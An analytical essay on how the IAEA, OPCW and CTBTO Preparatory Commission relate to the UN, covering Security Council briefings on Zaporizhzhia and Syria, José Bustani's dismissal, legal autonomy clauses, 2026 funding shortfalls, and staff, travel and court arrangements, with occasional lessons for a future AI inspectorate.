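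The mission, led by Grossi, reached the plant three weeks later, on 1 September. The Council meeting may have helped, but Ukraine and the G7 countries were also pressing for a visit. Ukraine had written to Grossi and the Secretary-General about it two days before the meeting. On 19 August, French officials reported that President Putin, after a telephone call with President Macron, had dropped his demand that the inspectors travel through Russia. That call probably did more than the Council's debate to remove the last obstacle.

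Some inspectors stayed at the plant, which Grossi called unprecedented when he returned to the Council on 6 September. Russia had requested this meeting too, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine*. It could call the meeting and ask for Grossi to speak, but it could not get him to blame Ukraine. Grossi proposed a nuclear safety and security protection zone around the plant. Secretary-General Guterres wanted Russia to withdraw its troops and equipment from a demilitarized perimeter, and Ukraine to promise not to move in. Nebenzia replied that the visit had shown that Ukrainian attacks were the only threat, but he regretted that an IAEA report had not named who was doing the shelling (the United Nations' *Zaporizhzhia Plant Must Have Security Protection Zone Around It*).

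Russia and Ukraine never agreed on the zone. In May 2023 Grossi instead gave the Council five principles. According to World Nuclear News' *Grossi says Zaporizhzhia principles 'step in right direction'*, he called them "the bare minimum". They included a ban on attacks from or against the plant and on keeping heavy weapons there. The Council did not vote on them. IAEA staff at the plant would watch for violations and Grossi would report them publicly, so any force the principles had depended on publicity.

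That was his fifth briefing on Ukraine, according to his IAEA statement for the sixth, in January 2024. In April 2024 he returned after new attacks on the plant and warned that the war was bringing a nuclear accident "dangerously close" (the United Nations' *Prospect of Nuclear Accident 'Dangerously Close' at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant in Ukraine*). The Council has never adopted a resolution on the plant, and Russia could veto one.

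Grossi has had more success dealing with the two governments himself. World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reported in September that a seventh local ceasefire was letting crews clear mines and restore the plant's external power. Grossi told the IAEA's Board that both sides had "engaged constructively". Two months later the plant again lost all external power, according to APA's *Grossi* (2026), so even these deals protected the plant only for limited periods.

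### The quarrel over who could speak on Syria

The arguments over Syria were about who should address the Security Council and whether they should do so in public. On 12 May 2020 Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, was to discuss his investigators' finding that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. Estonia, which held the Council's presidency, chose a closed videoconference instead of the planned formal session, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia, China Skip Syrian Chemical Weapons Meeting* (2020). Russia and China did not attend. Vasily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador to the UN, complained that the closed format undermined "the prerogatives of state parties" to the Chemical Weapons Convention, Atalayar reported. His complaint is close to the concern behind the mandate clause, that the OPCW's staff might bypass its member states when dealing with the Security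 Council.

When Russia held the presidency that October, it invited José Bustani to speak. Bustani, the former Director-General who had signed the relationship agreement in 2000, had criticized the OPCW's handling of the alleged chemical attack in Douma. Britain objected that he had left the organization in 2002 and had nothing relevant to add. Only three members voted to hear him, while six voted against and six abstained, according to the United Nations' *Despite COVID-19, Efforts to Verify Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons Stockpile Continue*. Nebenzia then read Bustani's statement to the Council himself.

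Germany's ambassador pointed out that the Council had similarly refused in 2018 to hear the UN's own human rights chief. The Dutch presidency had wanted to invite him, but Russia forced a vote and the invitation fell one vote short.

Arias returned to the Council on 11 December 2020, this time in public. He said that nineteen questions about Syria's declaration of its weapons were still open, and that evidence indicated Syria had produced nerve agents, or loaded them into weapons, at a plant it claimed never to have used for production. Nebenzia asked him a long list of questions and urged him to come regularly (United Nations, *Syria's Chemical Weapons Declaration Cannot Be Considered Accurate, Complete*). When Arias next appeared, in June 2021, Nebenzia said the meeting should help to improve the "deplorable situation" in the OPCW (Arab News, *Syria has likely used chemical weapons 17 times*).

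After that, Russia complained that Arias stayed away. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, thanked Ghana for inviting Arias during its Security Council presidency in November 2022 and called his refusal "predictable", TASS reported. At another meeting, Russia's representative accused him of "running away from the Council like a kindergartner", according to a United Nations summary. Arias was within his rights, because under the agreement the Director-General "may" attend and the Council cannot summon him. But his absence gave Russia an easy argument, and Ireland and other supporters of the OPCW had to defend the organisation without him.

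When Arias returned to the Security Council in February 2023, he brought Santiago Oñate-Laborde, who led the team that identifies those responsible for chemical attacks. Russia's representative, Nebenzia, expressed "categorical disagreement" with Oñate-Laborde's presence, arguing that several members did not recognize the team as legitimate (UN Security Council record). Arias had to speak a second time to answer comments that the briefing was "empty" (United Nations summary).

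None of these appearances led the Security Council to act against Syria. The OPCW's Conference did suspend Syria's voting rights four months after the December 2020 briefing, but France had already proposed this on behalf of 46 states when Arias spoke. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, only after the Assad government had fallen, according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026). *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), from the same agency, reports that four months later Sabrina Dallafior, the new Director-General, praised Syria's cooperation in destroying the old government's weapons.

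### Whether a briefing has changed a decision

The head of the Preparatory Commission has met less controversy at the Security Council. Robert Floyd briefed it on 27 September 2021 to encourage ratification of the test-ban treaty, at a meeting that Ireland arranged as Council president for the treaty's twenty-fifth anniversary. None of the states whose ratification was then still needed for the treaty to enter into force has ratified it since.

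Iraq is the best evidence that a briefing can affect what the Council decides. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a resolution that would open the way to war, but they could not find nine votes and gave up on 17 March. ElBaradei's evidence made it easier for undecided members to hold out, though France had also threatened a veto. The invasion still began three days later.

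ElBaradei also had more than the right to attend. In resolution 1441, the Council had asked the IAEA to inspect Iraq and report back, so members were waiting for his findings before they decided. Grossi and Arias mostly spoke to a Council whose permanent members had already taken sides. Their briefings were still useful because they gave the other members facts and put some pressure on the states concerned, but neither man could point to a Council decision he had changed.

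### When the governing organ is divided

When member states disagree, an executive head can still carry out the decisions they have already made. Arias told the Security Council in June 2021 that all the existing mandates on Syria "remain binding on all States Parties, and also on the Secretariat" (OPCW, 2021). Russia could dispute the investigators' conclusions every month, but it could not stop their work without a new decision by the OPCW's members, and it did not have the votes for one.

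An executive head can also use publicity and private negotiation, as Grossi has at Zaporizhzhia. These work best when the governments concerned want something from the executive head. Russia and Ukraine both want to avoid a meltdown, whereas Assad's government had little reason to help establish that it had gassed its own people.

An executive head still cannot refer a case alone, and Grossi had to wait fifteen months for the Board to report Iran. The head of an AI body might have much less time, for example if inspectors learned that a company was days away from finishing a forbidden training run. Under terms like the IAEA's, the head could immediately send the Security Council a written warning and ask a friendly member to call a meeting. Under terms like the OPCW's, the head might first need a mandate from the governing organ, where the company's home government would take part in the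 discussion. The company's chief executive would need only an invitation from the Council to speak there.

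## Legal independence and the duty to follow UN policy

All three agreements oblige the organization to take some account of UN policy, but none lets the UN give it orders. The IAEA's obligations go furthest, partly because its founding governments disagreed about how closely it should be tied to the UN.

### How the agreements describe each body

Under Article I of the IAEA's agreement with the UN, the Agency works "under the aegis of the United Nations as specified in this Agreement", but also functions "as an autonomous international organization". "Aegis" means protection or sponsorship, so the two phrases are in tension. The words "as specified in this Agreement" partly reconcile them, because they suggest that the UN has only the authority over the Agency that the other articles give it.

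The text printed in the UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization* (2001) describes the OPCW as "independent" as well as autonomous, and drops the word "aegis". "Independent" probably adds little in law, since an autonomous organization already runs its own affairs. The loss of "aegis" matters more, because that word was the best argument for placing the UN above the Agency.

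The Preparatory Commission is only "an entity in working relationship with the United Nations", according to the agreement published by the United Nations. It has standing as an international organization and can make agreements, but no clause describes it as autonomous. The drafters may have thought the word too grand for an interim body. Omitting it seems to have done no harm, because the signatory states created the Commission by their own resolution and direct it.

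In all three agreements, the UN recognizes a status that the organization gets from another source. The OPCW, for example, gets its independence from the Chemical Weapons Convention and would keep it if its agreement with the UN ended. The recognition binds only the UN. Member states are not parties to these agreements, so a government that bullies the OPCW does not violate Article I of its agreement with the UN.

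| | IAEA | OPCW | Preparatory Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | "Autonomous", "under the aegis of the United Nations" | "Independent, autonomous" | "Entity in working relationship", with standing as an international organization |
| Duty toward UN policy | Act "in conformity with" UN disarmament policies | "Due regard" to UN disarmament policies | "Due regard" to UN policies that further the Charter's purposes and principles |
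| UN resolutions | The Agency must consider those relating to it | Director-General passes relevant ones to the OPCW's organs | Executive Secretary passes relevant ones to the Commission |
| Report on action taken | If the UN asks | As appropriate | As appropriate |
| Agreements with other organizations | Agency must inform the UN before and after | No duty | No duty |

### What the bodies owe to UN policy

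A body that must have "due regard" to a policy has to consider it but may depart from it. The IAEA has less discretion, since it must act "in conformity with" UN policies on "safeguarded world-wide disarmament" and with any international agreements made under them. The same words are in Article III of its Statute, so renegotiating its agreement with the UN would not remove the duty. The Preparatory Commission's duty is weaker but covers more subjects, because the purposes in the UN Charter include human rights and economic cooperation.

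It is hard to know what counts as UN policy. The General Assembly adopts dozens of disarmament resolutions a year, many of them over the objections of nuclear powers. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, was negotiated at a conference that the Assembly called and the nuclear-armed states boycotted. Read literally, the clause might require the IAEA to conform to that treaty, although several of the agency's most influential members reject it.

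The duty seems to have had little practical effect. According to an IAEA record, one delegate to the Agency's 1959 General Conference argued that the Agency was obliged to help with disarmament under its Statute and "particularly under Article VIII" of the UN agreement. Article VIII is about agenda items, so Article I would have supported the argument better.

The wording could matter more to an AI body. The General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI although the United States voted against it. An organization that had to act in conformity with the Assembly's AI policy might have to follow resolutions that its most important member had opposed. If it only had to give them "due regard", it could consider them without following them.

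The duty to respond to UN resolutions is lighter. Article V of the IAEA's agreement requires the Agency to consider any resolution about it from the General Assembly or a UN council and, if asked, to report what it did, but does not require it to follow the resolution's recommendations.

In 1958 the Economic and Social Council said it hoped the Agency would send it a report every year. An IAEA paper acknowledged that Article V required the Agency to consider the idea, but the Agency judged for itself when it would have something to report. Another IAEA document quotes the Board's opinion that the Agency's economic work might develop far enough to interest the Council before the next year's General Conference.

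The executive heads of the OPCW and the Preparatory Commission only have to pass UN resolutions on to the members and report back "as appropriate". Neither agreement specifies who decides what is appropriate, but presumably each body decides for itself.

The UN has a stronger means of influence that does not depend on any of these clauses. Article 48 of the UN Charter requires UN members to carry out the Security Council's decisions both directly and through the international agencies they belong to. If the Council made a binding decision about nuclear inspections, most governments on the IAEA's Board would have to vote accordingly, even though the Board itself would remain autonomous.

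Article XX of the IAEA's agreement requires the Agency to tell the UN what a planned formal agreement covers before concluding it with another intergovernmental organization, a specialized agency or certain non-governmental organizations. The Agency must also inform the UN once the agreement is concluded. The UN has no right to object. The OPCW and CTBTO do not have this duty. The clause does not cover agreements with individual states, so the Agency can conclude a safeguards agreement with Iran without notifying the UN beforehand, but it must notify the UN before concluding one with Euratom, the European atomic energy community.

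### Who wanted the IAEA closer to the UN

The Soviet Union wanted the Agency inside the UN. In October 1955 it proposed an amendment to base the General Assembly's study of their relationship on the idea that the Agency would be "within the framework of the United Nations". The First Committee rejected the amendment by 40 votes to 11, with 8 abstentions (United Nations, *First Committee, 771st Meeting*, 1955).

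Opposition to close ties was weaker than the vote suggests. The Netherlands and Yugoslavia both said they wanted a close relationship, but Yugoslavia abstained and the Dutch thought the planned study would cover the matter. Canada objected to deciding the study's outcome before Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had carried it out.

The United States wanted the Agency to have more independence from the UN, and in March 1956 it proposed an agreement like those of the specialized agencies, in a paper circulated by the United Nations (1956). The UN would recognize the Agency as a specialized agency that, "by virtue of its intergovernmental character and international responsibilities", should function as an autonomous organization. The General Assembly decided against calling the Agency a specialized agency, but Article I used the US wording on autonomy almost unchanged.

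The Soviet Union probably took this position partly because it could veto action in the Security Council but could expect to lose votes on the Agency's Board, as it regularly did in the General Assembly. The United States had less to fear from an autonomous Board, where it would have many allies.

Hammarskjöld completed his *Study of the question of the relationship* in April 1956. The General Assembly and the conference on the Agency's Statute later agreed on principles for the agreement between the Agency and the UN. On 29 May 1957, Hammarskjöld's advisory committee (Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, India, the Soviet Union and the United States) held two closed meetings to compare a draft by the UN Secretariat with changes proposed by the commission setting up the Agency.

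### Why "primarily" disappeared

The commission wanted the UN to recognize the Agency as "primarily responsible" for international work on peaceful atomic energy. Most objections came from UN officials, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Thirtieth Meeting (Closed)* (1957). Under-Secretary Ralph Bunche argued that this wording would irritate the specialized agencies by implying that their atomic work was secondary. Teaching about atomic energy in schools, for example, was UNESCO's responsibility. His colleague Martin Hill reported that the International Labour Organization (ILO) feared losing responsibility for the safety of nuclear workers.

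Most of the governments disagreed:

- Britain said the word correctly described the Agency's role, which would be primary but not exclusive.
- The United States agreed but was willing to add a phrase protecting the specialized agencies.
- Brazil wanted to keep the word and leave the details to later agreements with those agencies.
- France admitted that the Statute did not justify the word, but thought it useful for showing that atomic research should be centralized in the Agency.
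- Canada thought it could be read as a qualification, since it did not exclude other bodies.
- India considered it unnecessary.

Hammarskjöld acknowledged that the majority wanted to keep "primarily" and reserved his own position. Less than four weeks later, on 24 June, the committee and the commission approved a text without the word. The United Nations' *Draft Relationship Agreement* (1957), which went to the General Assembly in July, also omits it. The specialized agencies' resistance is the most likely reason the majority gave way.

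Instead of what it had sought, the commission got an exchange of letters about the Agency's "leading position" between Hammarskjöld and the commission's president, Carlos Bernardes of Brazil. The Agency's General Conference noted the letters when it approved the agreement, according to the IAEA's *Relationship Agreement between the Agency and the United Nations* (1957), and so did the General Assembly. A lawyer could therefore use them to interpret Article I, but they gave the Agency no authority over UNESCO or the ILO. The dispute had been about how to divide responsibilities among the agencies, and hardly about the UN's control over the IAEA.

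The question of control came up more directly in the discussion of agenda items. Bernardes wanted each side to have the same duty to put the other's proposals on its agenda. Hammarskjöld replied that the UN Charter did not let him promise this, and reminded the committee that the Agency was to work under the UN's aegis. Canada took the phrase to imply the UN's "over-all authority", and Vasily Emelyanov, the Soviet member, said it was meant to show a closer relationship with the UN than the specialized agencies had. Hammarskjöld got most of what he wanted, so the UN can still put items on the IAEA's provisional agenda, while the IAEA can only propose items to the UN.

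Several of the afternoon's smaller arguments concerned the Agency's freedom. In the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Thirty-First Meeting (Closed)* (1957), Bernardes reported that some members of his commission thought sending the Agency's budget to the General Assembly for comment would reduce its autonomy. The committee kept the requirement. Hill also wanted the Agency to notify the UN before negotiating with another organization, although he admitted that the UN "had never intervened" after receiving such notice from others. The final Article XX requires notice before an agreement is concluded, so the notice may come quite late in the talks.

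The Agency's side won some points too. To protect the Agency's freedom of action, the commission had wanted it to cooperate only in "appropriate" coordination measures recommended by the UN. Bunche called the word meaningless because nobody had specified who would decide what was appropriate. The committee dropped it, but the final text requires cooperation only "in accordance with" the Agency's Statute, which protects the Agency better. The committee also agreed to ask the Agency to act on UN resolutions with all possible promptness, but neither the July draft nor the final agreement includes that request.

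### The OPCW talks of 1997 to 2000

The OPCW took longer to reach an agreement with the UN, and much of the delay was its own. The General Assembly invited talks in May 1997, but the OPCW's Conference did not endorse a draft until July 1999, when it authorized its chairman to consult the UN on the basis of that draft (OPCW, 2000).

The OPCW's decisions from this period record the steps taken but not the arguments behind them, so the main evidence of what was at issue is the agreement itself. It gives the UN less authority, and the member states more, than the IAEA's agreement does. It omits the word "aegis" and replaces "in conformity with" with "due regard". It also gives confidential information stronger protection and requires the Director-General to have the Executive Council's mandate to report to the Security Council. The members seem to have worried that the UN would learn industrial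 secrets and that their Director-General would go to the Security Council without their approval.

The two organizations had settled any differences by 1 September 2000, when the OPCW's Executive Council authorized José Bustani, the Director-General, to sign. The text attached to that decision matches the one that took effect, apart from spelling and small drafting details. The OPCW's Conference approved it without changes the following May (OPCW, 2001). Less than a year later, the United States was trying to remove Bustani.

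### The dismissal of José Bustani

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led the OPCW since May 1997. In May 2000 the Conference renewed his appointment by acclamation for a second four-year term, to run until May 2005. But on 28 February 2002 the American representative asked him to resign, according to *Judgment No. 2232*, which the ILO's Administrative Tribunal, a court for staff disputes, delivered in July 2003. Bustani later said that John Bolton, then an American under secretary of state, had come to his office and given him 24 hours to leave, according to the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*.

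He refused, and on 21 March the United States proposed a motion of no confidence in him at the Executive Council. Seventeen members voted for it, five voted against and eighteen abstained. The motion needed 28 votes, so it failed.

The United States then called a special session of the Conference, where abstentions do not count. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. Those 48 were fewer than half of the states taking part, but far more than two-thirds of those voting for or against. The Arms Control Association lists the seven opponents as Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia.

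The official reason for dismissing Bustani was bad management. The American statement to the session, published by the OPCW, said that his "mismanagement and negligence" had already undercut the organization. The United States also accused him of poor financial control and of destroying staff morale. He answered the charges in writing and addressed the session on 21 April (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session*, 2002). But the governments hearing his defense would also vote on his dismissal, and there was no independent body to examine the evidence.

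Many people suspected that the real reason for Bustani's removal was Iraq. He wanted Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country while the Bush administration was building its case for war. In March 2002, according to the Associated Press story *Bolton's role in diplomat's ouster questioned*, Bolton's office accused Bustani of seeking an "inappropriate role" in Iraq and argued that the matter belonged to the Security Council. The argument had some merit, because the Council had its own inspectorate for Iraq. But recruiting new members was part of Bustani's job, as two former American arms control officials, Ralph Earle and Avis Bohlen, told the AP.

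Bolton said in 2003 that Iraq was "completely irrelevant" to Bustani's responsibilities. Heinrich Reimann, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the special session, was less certain. In a 2005 Associated Press report carried by the Sun Journal, he said many had believed the Americans wanted no outside meddling over Iraq and that this "could be the case". He called the dismissal an "unfortunate precedent".

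Both explanations, his management and his policies, may be partly true. The timing suggests that management was not the only reason, since the United States had joined in renewing his appointment less than two years earlier. The OPCW later said that some members already had doubts at the time of the renewal and that there was no other candidate.

### What the Tribunal decided

Bustani asked the Administrative Tribunal to annul his dismissal. The OPCW argued that he was not a staff member and that the Conference had made a political decision, which no staff court could review. The Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that ending an official's appointment early was an administrative decision, even if the motives were political and the decision came from the organization's highest body.

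On the merits, the judges found that the special session had been properly convened and that the Conference had broad powers, but they called the reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague". They reasoned that an executive head could not be independent if the governments that appointed him could remove him whenever they liked, because he would be exposed to political pressure. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify a dismissal in exceptional cases, but only after a fair procedure before an impartial body, and Bustani had not been given such a procedure.

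The Tribunal set the decision aside and ordered the OPCW to pay his salary up to May 2005, less what it had already paid him for leaving. It also awarded him 50,000 euros in moral damages. He had asked for a million, which he intended to give to the OPCW's assistance programme for developing countries. He did not ask for his job back, and by then the OPCW had a new Director-General.

The ruling applied employment law to a decision that governments had considered theirs to make. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the case, points out that the head of an international organization is a political leader as well as an employee. Governments can reasonably want to replace a political leader they no longer trust, even if he has done nothing that would get an ordinary official dismissed. The Tribunal gave more weight to the executive head's independence, which it said is protected in part by a limited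 term of office.

### Whether "autonomous" protected him

The agreement with the UN did not help Bustani. The Tribunal never mentioned the agreement or the words "independent" and "autonomous" in its Article I. It relied on his contract, the general principles of the international civil service, and Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids the Director-General to take instructions from any government. He could go to the Tribunal because the OPCW had accepted its authority over staff disputes in July 1997, three years before signing the UN agreement. Bustani himself had sent the letter of acceptance as Director-General.

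Article I could not have protected Bustani, because the pressure to remove him came from a member state. The UN had no vote in either meeting. The United States paid 22 percent of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told the Arms Control Association that Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Bustani seems to have understood that the danger came from member states. OPCW (2002) lists three letters attached to his defence, which went to Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, and to the foreign ministers of the other member states.

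The UN did play a small part in the argument, because Bolton's office cited the Security Council's responsibility for Iraq to portray Bustani as exceeding his role. The United States had a veto in the Council but not in the OPCW, so appealing to the UN's authority was also a way to move the question to a body where Washington could control the outcome.

The IAEA had a similar dispute with a different result. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, who had contradicted its claims about Iraq's nuclear programme, but it dropped its opposition after finding too little support on the Board. The IAEA was "autonomous" and Bustani's OPCW was "independent", so the wording does not explain why ElBaradei kept his post and Bustani lost his. ElBaradei had more governments behind him, and the United States was trying to block a reappointment, which is more common than dismissing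 someone mid-term.

Cases of the UN itself pressuring one of these bodies are harder to find. The closest may be Iraq in 1991, when the Security Council asked the IAEA to inspect nuclear sites and let its own Special Commission, UNSCOM, designate additional ones. An autonomous organization was taking directions from a UN body about where to inspect. But the Agency accepted the arrangement, and its inspectors gained far more access than they had under Iraq's safeguards agreement.

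The UN's own experience suggests that an official inside it would be no safer from removal by a single government, though supporters of a close tie might argue otherwise. In November 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali after the Security Council's other fourteen members had voted for it. To remove Bustani from the OPCW, the United States had to persuade 47 other governments to vote with it.

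## Money, staff, courts and field security

An organization can rely on the UN for pay scales, travel documents and safe access to war zones without taking orders from it. The relationship agreements cover pay and travel in their administrative articles, but none mentions the protection of inspectors, for which the bodies have probably depended on the UN most.

### Who pays

Member states pay the regular budgets of all three bodies directly. Only the IAEA has to submit its annual budget to the UN General Assembly, which may make recommendations on "the administrative aspects" under Article XVI of their agreement. The Assembly could comment on the cost of translation, for example, but not on the number of inspections in Iran, and the Agency could ignore its recommendations. The OPCW and the CTBTO Preparatory Commission agree only to follow the UN's standard budgetary practices as far as they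 can.

The UN has more influence over how states divide the costs. Every three years the General Assembly adopts a scale that fixes each member's share of the UN's costs, based mainly on the size of its economy. The Preparatory Commission adjusts this scale to its own membership and uses it to set members' dues, according to CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*. The IAEA and the OPCW do much the same, so the United States and China pay the largest shares in all three organizations.

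This has left all three bodies, and the UN itself, waiting for money.

| | Yearly budget | Unpaid dues |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Roughly €400 million | €124.2 million, as reported in May 2026 |
| OPCW | €83 million | About €20 million in November 2026 |
| Preparatory Commission | Roughly $130 million | China, among others, had not paid its 2026 dues in full by 9 August |
| United Nations, regular budget | $3.45 billion | $1.586 billion on 1 December 2025 |

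On 23 November 2026, the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that a quarter of the year's budget was missing, according to Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). This was mainly because the United States had not paid its full contribution. Dallafior said she had ordered a pause in operations from 1 December to take stock and revise the plans for 2027, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026).

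The pause could interrupt the destruction of banned munitions in Syria for lack of money, even though the country's new government cooperates with the OPCW. A month earlier, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) had warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

At the IAEA, unpaid contributions had reached nearly a third of the 2025 total by May 2026, an increase that the EU (2026) called unprecedented. In June Rafael Grossi told the Board that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not yet paid, according to the EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). The United States and China are due to pay 45 per cent of the budget between them and have increasingly paid late, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*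 (2026). The Agency was still issuing inspection reports in November, so some money evidently arrived. Its staff want to enlarge its cash reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, enough for one month, and the EU supports this.

The Preparatory Commission froze its budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms, so inflation will reduce its real value, according to CTBTO (2026). Egypt and Israel, which have not ratified the test-ban treaty, had paid their contributions in full by 9 August, but China had not, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). The EU noted that collection had improved slightly during 2026 but still asked the Commission's staff about contingency plans.

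The CTBTO's Preparatory Commission has the strictest rule on late payment, because non-payment affects a state's voting rights after 365 days. At the IAEA and the OPCW, a state loses its vote only when it owes two years' dues. A large contributor can therefore pay late enough to cause a cash crisis at any of the three without losing its vote.

UN funding would hardly have been safer. In October 2025 António Guterres warned that the UN faced a "race to bankruptcy" (Global Issues, *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget*, 2025). He blamed late payment and the "return of credits", a rule under which the UN credits unspent money back to its members, even when they paid too late for it to be spent.

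The General Assembly then approved a budget for 2026 with about 15 per cent less money and nearly 19 per cent fewer staff, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves $3.45 Billion UN Regular Budget For 2026* (2025). The research institute IISD reported that the UN would abolish 2,900 posts. Despite these cuts, the UN's budget chief, Chandramuli Ramanathan, said on 1 July 2026 that the money would run out by September, according to Sichirliiscaia's *UN warns funding may last only until end of August*. The UN was waiting for payments from the United States and China.

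An AI inspectorate funded from the UN's regular budget would probably have shared in the cuts. A separate budget would have protected it from the cuts but not from late payments. The two governments responsible for the late payments are also the ones whose companies the inspectorate would most need to inspect.

### Pay, pensions and staff disputes

The IAEA's agreement ties it much more closely to the UN in staff matters than the other two bodies' agreements do. Article XVIII aims at common personnel standards, a common pension fund and machinery for settling employment disputes. The OPCW and the Commission promise only to consult the UN about terms of employment and to cooperate in exchanging staff. In practice the difference is smaller, because all three follow the UN's common system of salaries and allowances.

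The IAEA joined the UN Joint Staff Pension Fund on 1 October 1958. It agreed to treat its payments to the fund as "preferred debts", due immediately after salaries. If it stopped paying, it would also owe its share of any shortfall, as calculated by actuaries. These terms protect staff, but when cash is short they also put pension contributions ahead of inspectors' flights and laboratory work.

The OPCW stayed out of the UN Joint Staff Pension Fund (UNJSPF) for more than 27 years. It had its own Provident Fund, a savings scheme to which both staff and employer contributed. By 2023 its member states had concluded that this arrangement put the organization "increasingly at a disadvantage" (OPCW decision, 2023). The scheme's outside manager was also about to withdraw, according to the OPCW's *57th Session of the Advisory Body on Administrative and Financial Matters (ABAF)* (2024). The OPCW applied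 to join the UN fund in December 2022 and became a member on 1 January 2025 (UNJSPF).

To join the UN pension fund, the OPCW agreed to pay an entry fee of $25,000 plus $20 for each participant (OPCW, 2024), and it expected no extra cost to its budget. But it had to accept the fund's rules "as they may be amended from time to time thereafter", and the UN General Assembly makes the amendments. Organizations that are not specialized agencies can join the fund only if they take part in the UN's common pay system. Before the OPCW joined, the UN commission that oversees that system confirmed that the OPCW generally took part in it.

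An organization that offers its staff a UN pension would find it hard to pay some of its experts far more than the UN scale. This may not matter much for chemists, but an AI body would compete with leading companies for engineers, and might have to choose between offering a UN pension and paying enough to attract the right people.

The Preparatory Commission shows that a UN pension is not essential. It has its own Provident Fund, and CTBTO reported that only 5 per cent of its posts were vacant in 2025. Staff who move to or from a UN employer can transfer their pension rights under UNJSPF's *Agreement on the transfer of pension rights* (2018), which gives the Commission some of the benefit of the UN fund without making it subject to the fund's rules.

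Staff of all three bodies take ordinary employment disputes, including those over dismissal, to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which ruled for José Bustani. Pension disputes at the IAEA and the OPCW, which belong to the UN pension fund, go to a UN tribunal instead. The IAEA accepted this arrangement in 1963, and the OPCW did so when it joined the fund.

### Why inspectors carry a UN travel document

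Inspectors need to cross borders quickly, often into countries that distrust the inspectors' home governments. The UN laissez-passer identifies the holder as an international official travelling on duty. An American inspector entering Iran, for example, can present it instead of relying only on an American passport. The document works only in countries that recognize it. It does not replace a visa or give immunity from arrest, which depends on separate agreements with the countries concerned.

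The UN controls the supply of travel documents for IAEA officials. Under an exchange of letters in June 1958, the IAEA's Director General requests each document from the UN's European office in Geneva, or from New York in urgent cases. The Agency must return it when it expires or the official leaves. Either side can end the arrangement with six months' notice. In theory, this gives the UN some power over the Agency's work, though it is hard to imagine a Secretary-General using it.

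Article IX of the OPCW's agreement, in the text approved by the UN General Assembly, requires the travel arrangements to take account of the special needs of verification as far as possible. Those needs presumably include speed, because the Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member state request a "challenge inspection" at another's site, and the team can arrive at the border with as little as 12 hours' notice. Staff of the CTBTO Preparatory Commission may also use the UN laissez-passer, although they cannot yet carry out inspections under the test-ban treaty.

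The IAEA's agreement includes another travel right that the later agreements omit. Article XIX requires the UN to invite IAEA staff and representatives of IAEA members to the UN headquarters district in New York when they have official business there. The United States, as host, has agreed not to impede travel by people the UN invites on official business. A body with officials from countries on bad terms with the United States would have good reason to want the same clause.

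A state can still legally keep inspectors out, whatever travel documents they hold. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its safeguards agreement allowed.

### Who may ask the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, hears lawsuits only between states. An international organization can only ask it for an advisory opinion on a legal question, which is not binding but carries great authority. The three bodies have very different access to this procedure.

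Article X of the IAEA's agreement commits the UN to enabling the Agency's General Conference and Board of Governors to request advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice. The General Assembly gave both organs a standing authorization on 14 November 1957, the day it approved the agreement. Either organ can ask the Court about any legal question within the scope of the Agency's work, except one about the Agency's relations with the UN or the specialized agencies.

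Under Article VII, the OPCW must submit each request for an advisory opinion to the General Assembly, which decides on it under Article 96 of the UN Charter. The Assembly could refuse, or perhaps change the question. The drafters may have been following the Charter more closely than the IAEA's did, since Article 96 provides for standing authorizations only for UN organs and specialized agencies, and the OPCW is neither. The IAEA is neither as well, but it received a standing authorization in 1957, apparently without objection.

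The CTBTO Preparatory Commission's agreement with the United Nations does not let it request advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice, as the IAEA and OPCW can. Like them, the Commission must supply information if the Court requests it, under Article VIII of its agreement.

The Court's published cases include no request for an advisory opinion from any of the three organizations. The IAEA's record is the most interesting, because the legality of its actions against Iran has been in dispute for twenty years. One likely reason it has made no request is that doing so needs a majority on the Board or in the General Conference. A majority that has just found a state in non-compliance has little to gain from asking judges whether it was right, and the states that voted against the finding cannot make a request by themselves.

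A standing right also covers only questions within the organization's own work, a limit that does not apply to the Assembly. In 1996 the Court refused on this ground to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of using nuclear weapons, but on the same day it answered a similar question from the General Assembly. The OPCW's route through the Assembly is slower and more political, but no permanent member has a veto there. For the IAEA, the standing right has no drawback but has so far achieved nothing. It might be more useful to a body whose new treaty contains many untested terms, such as "training" an AI model.

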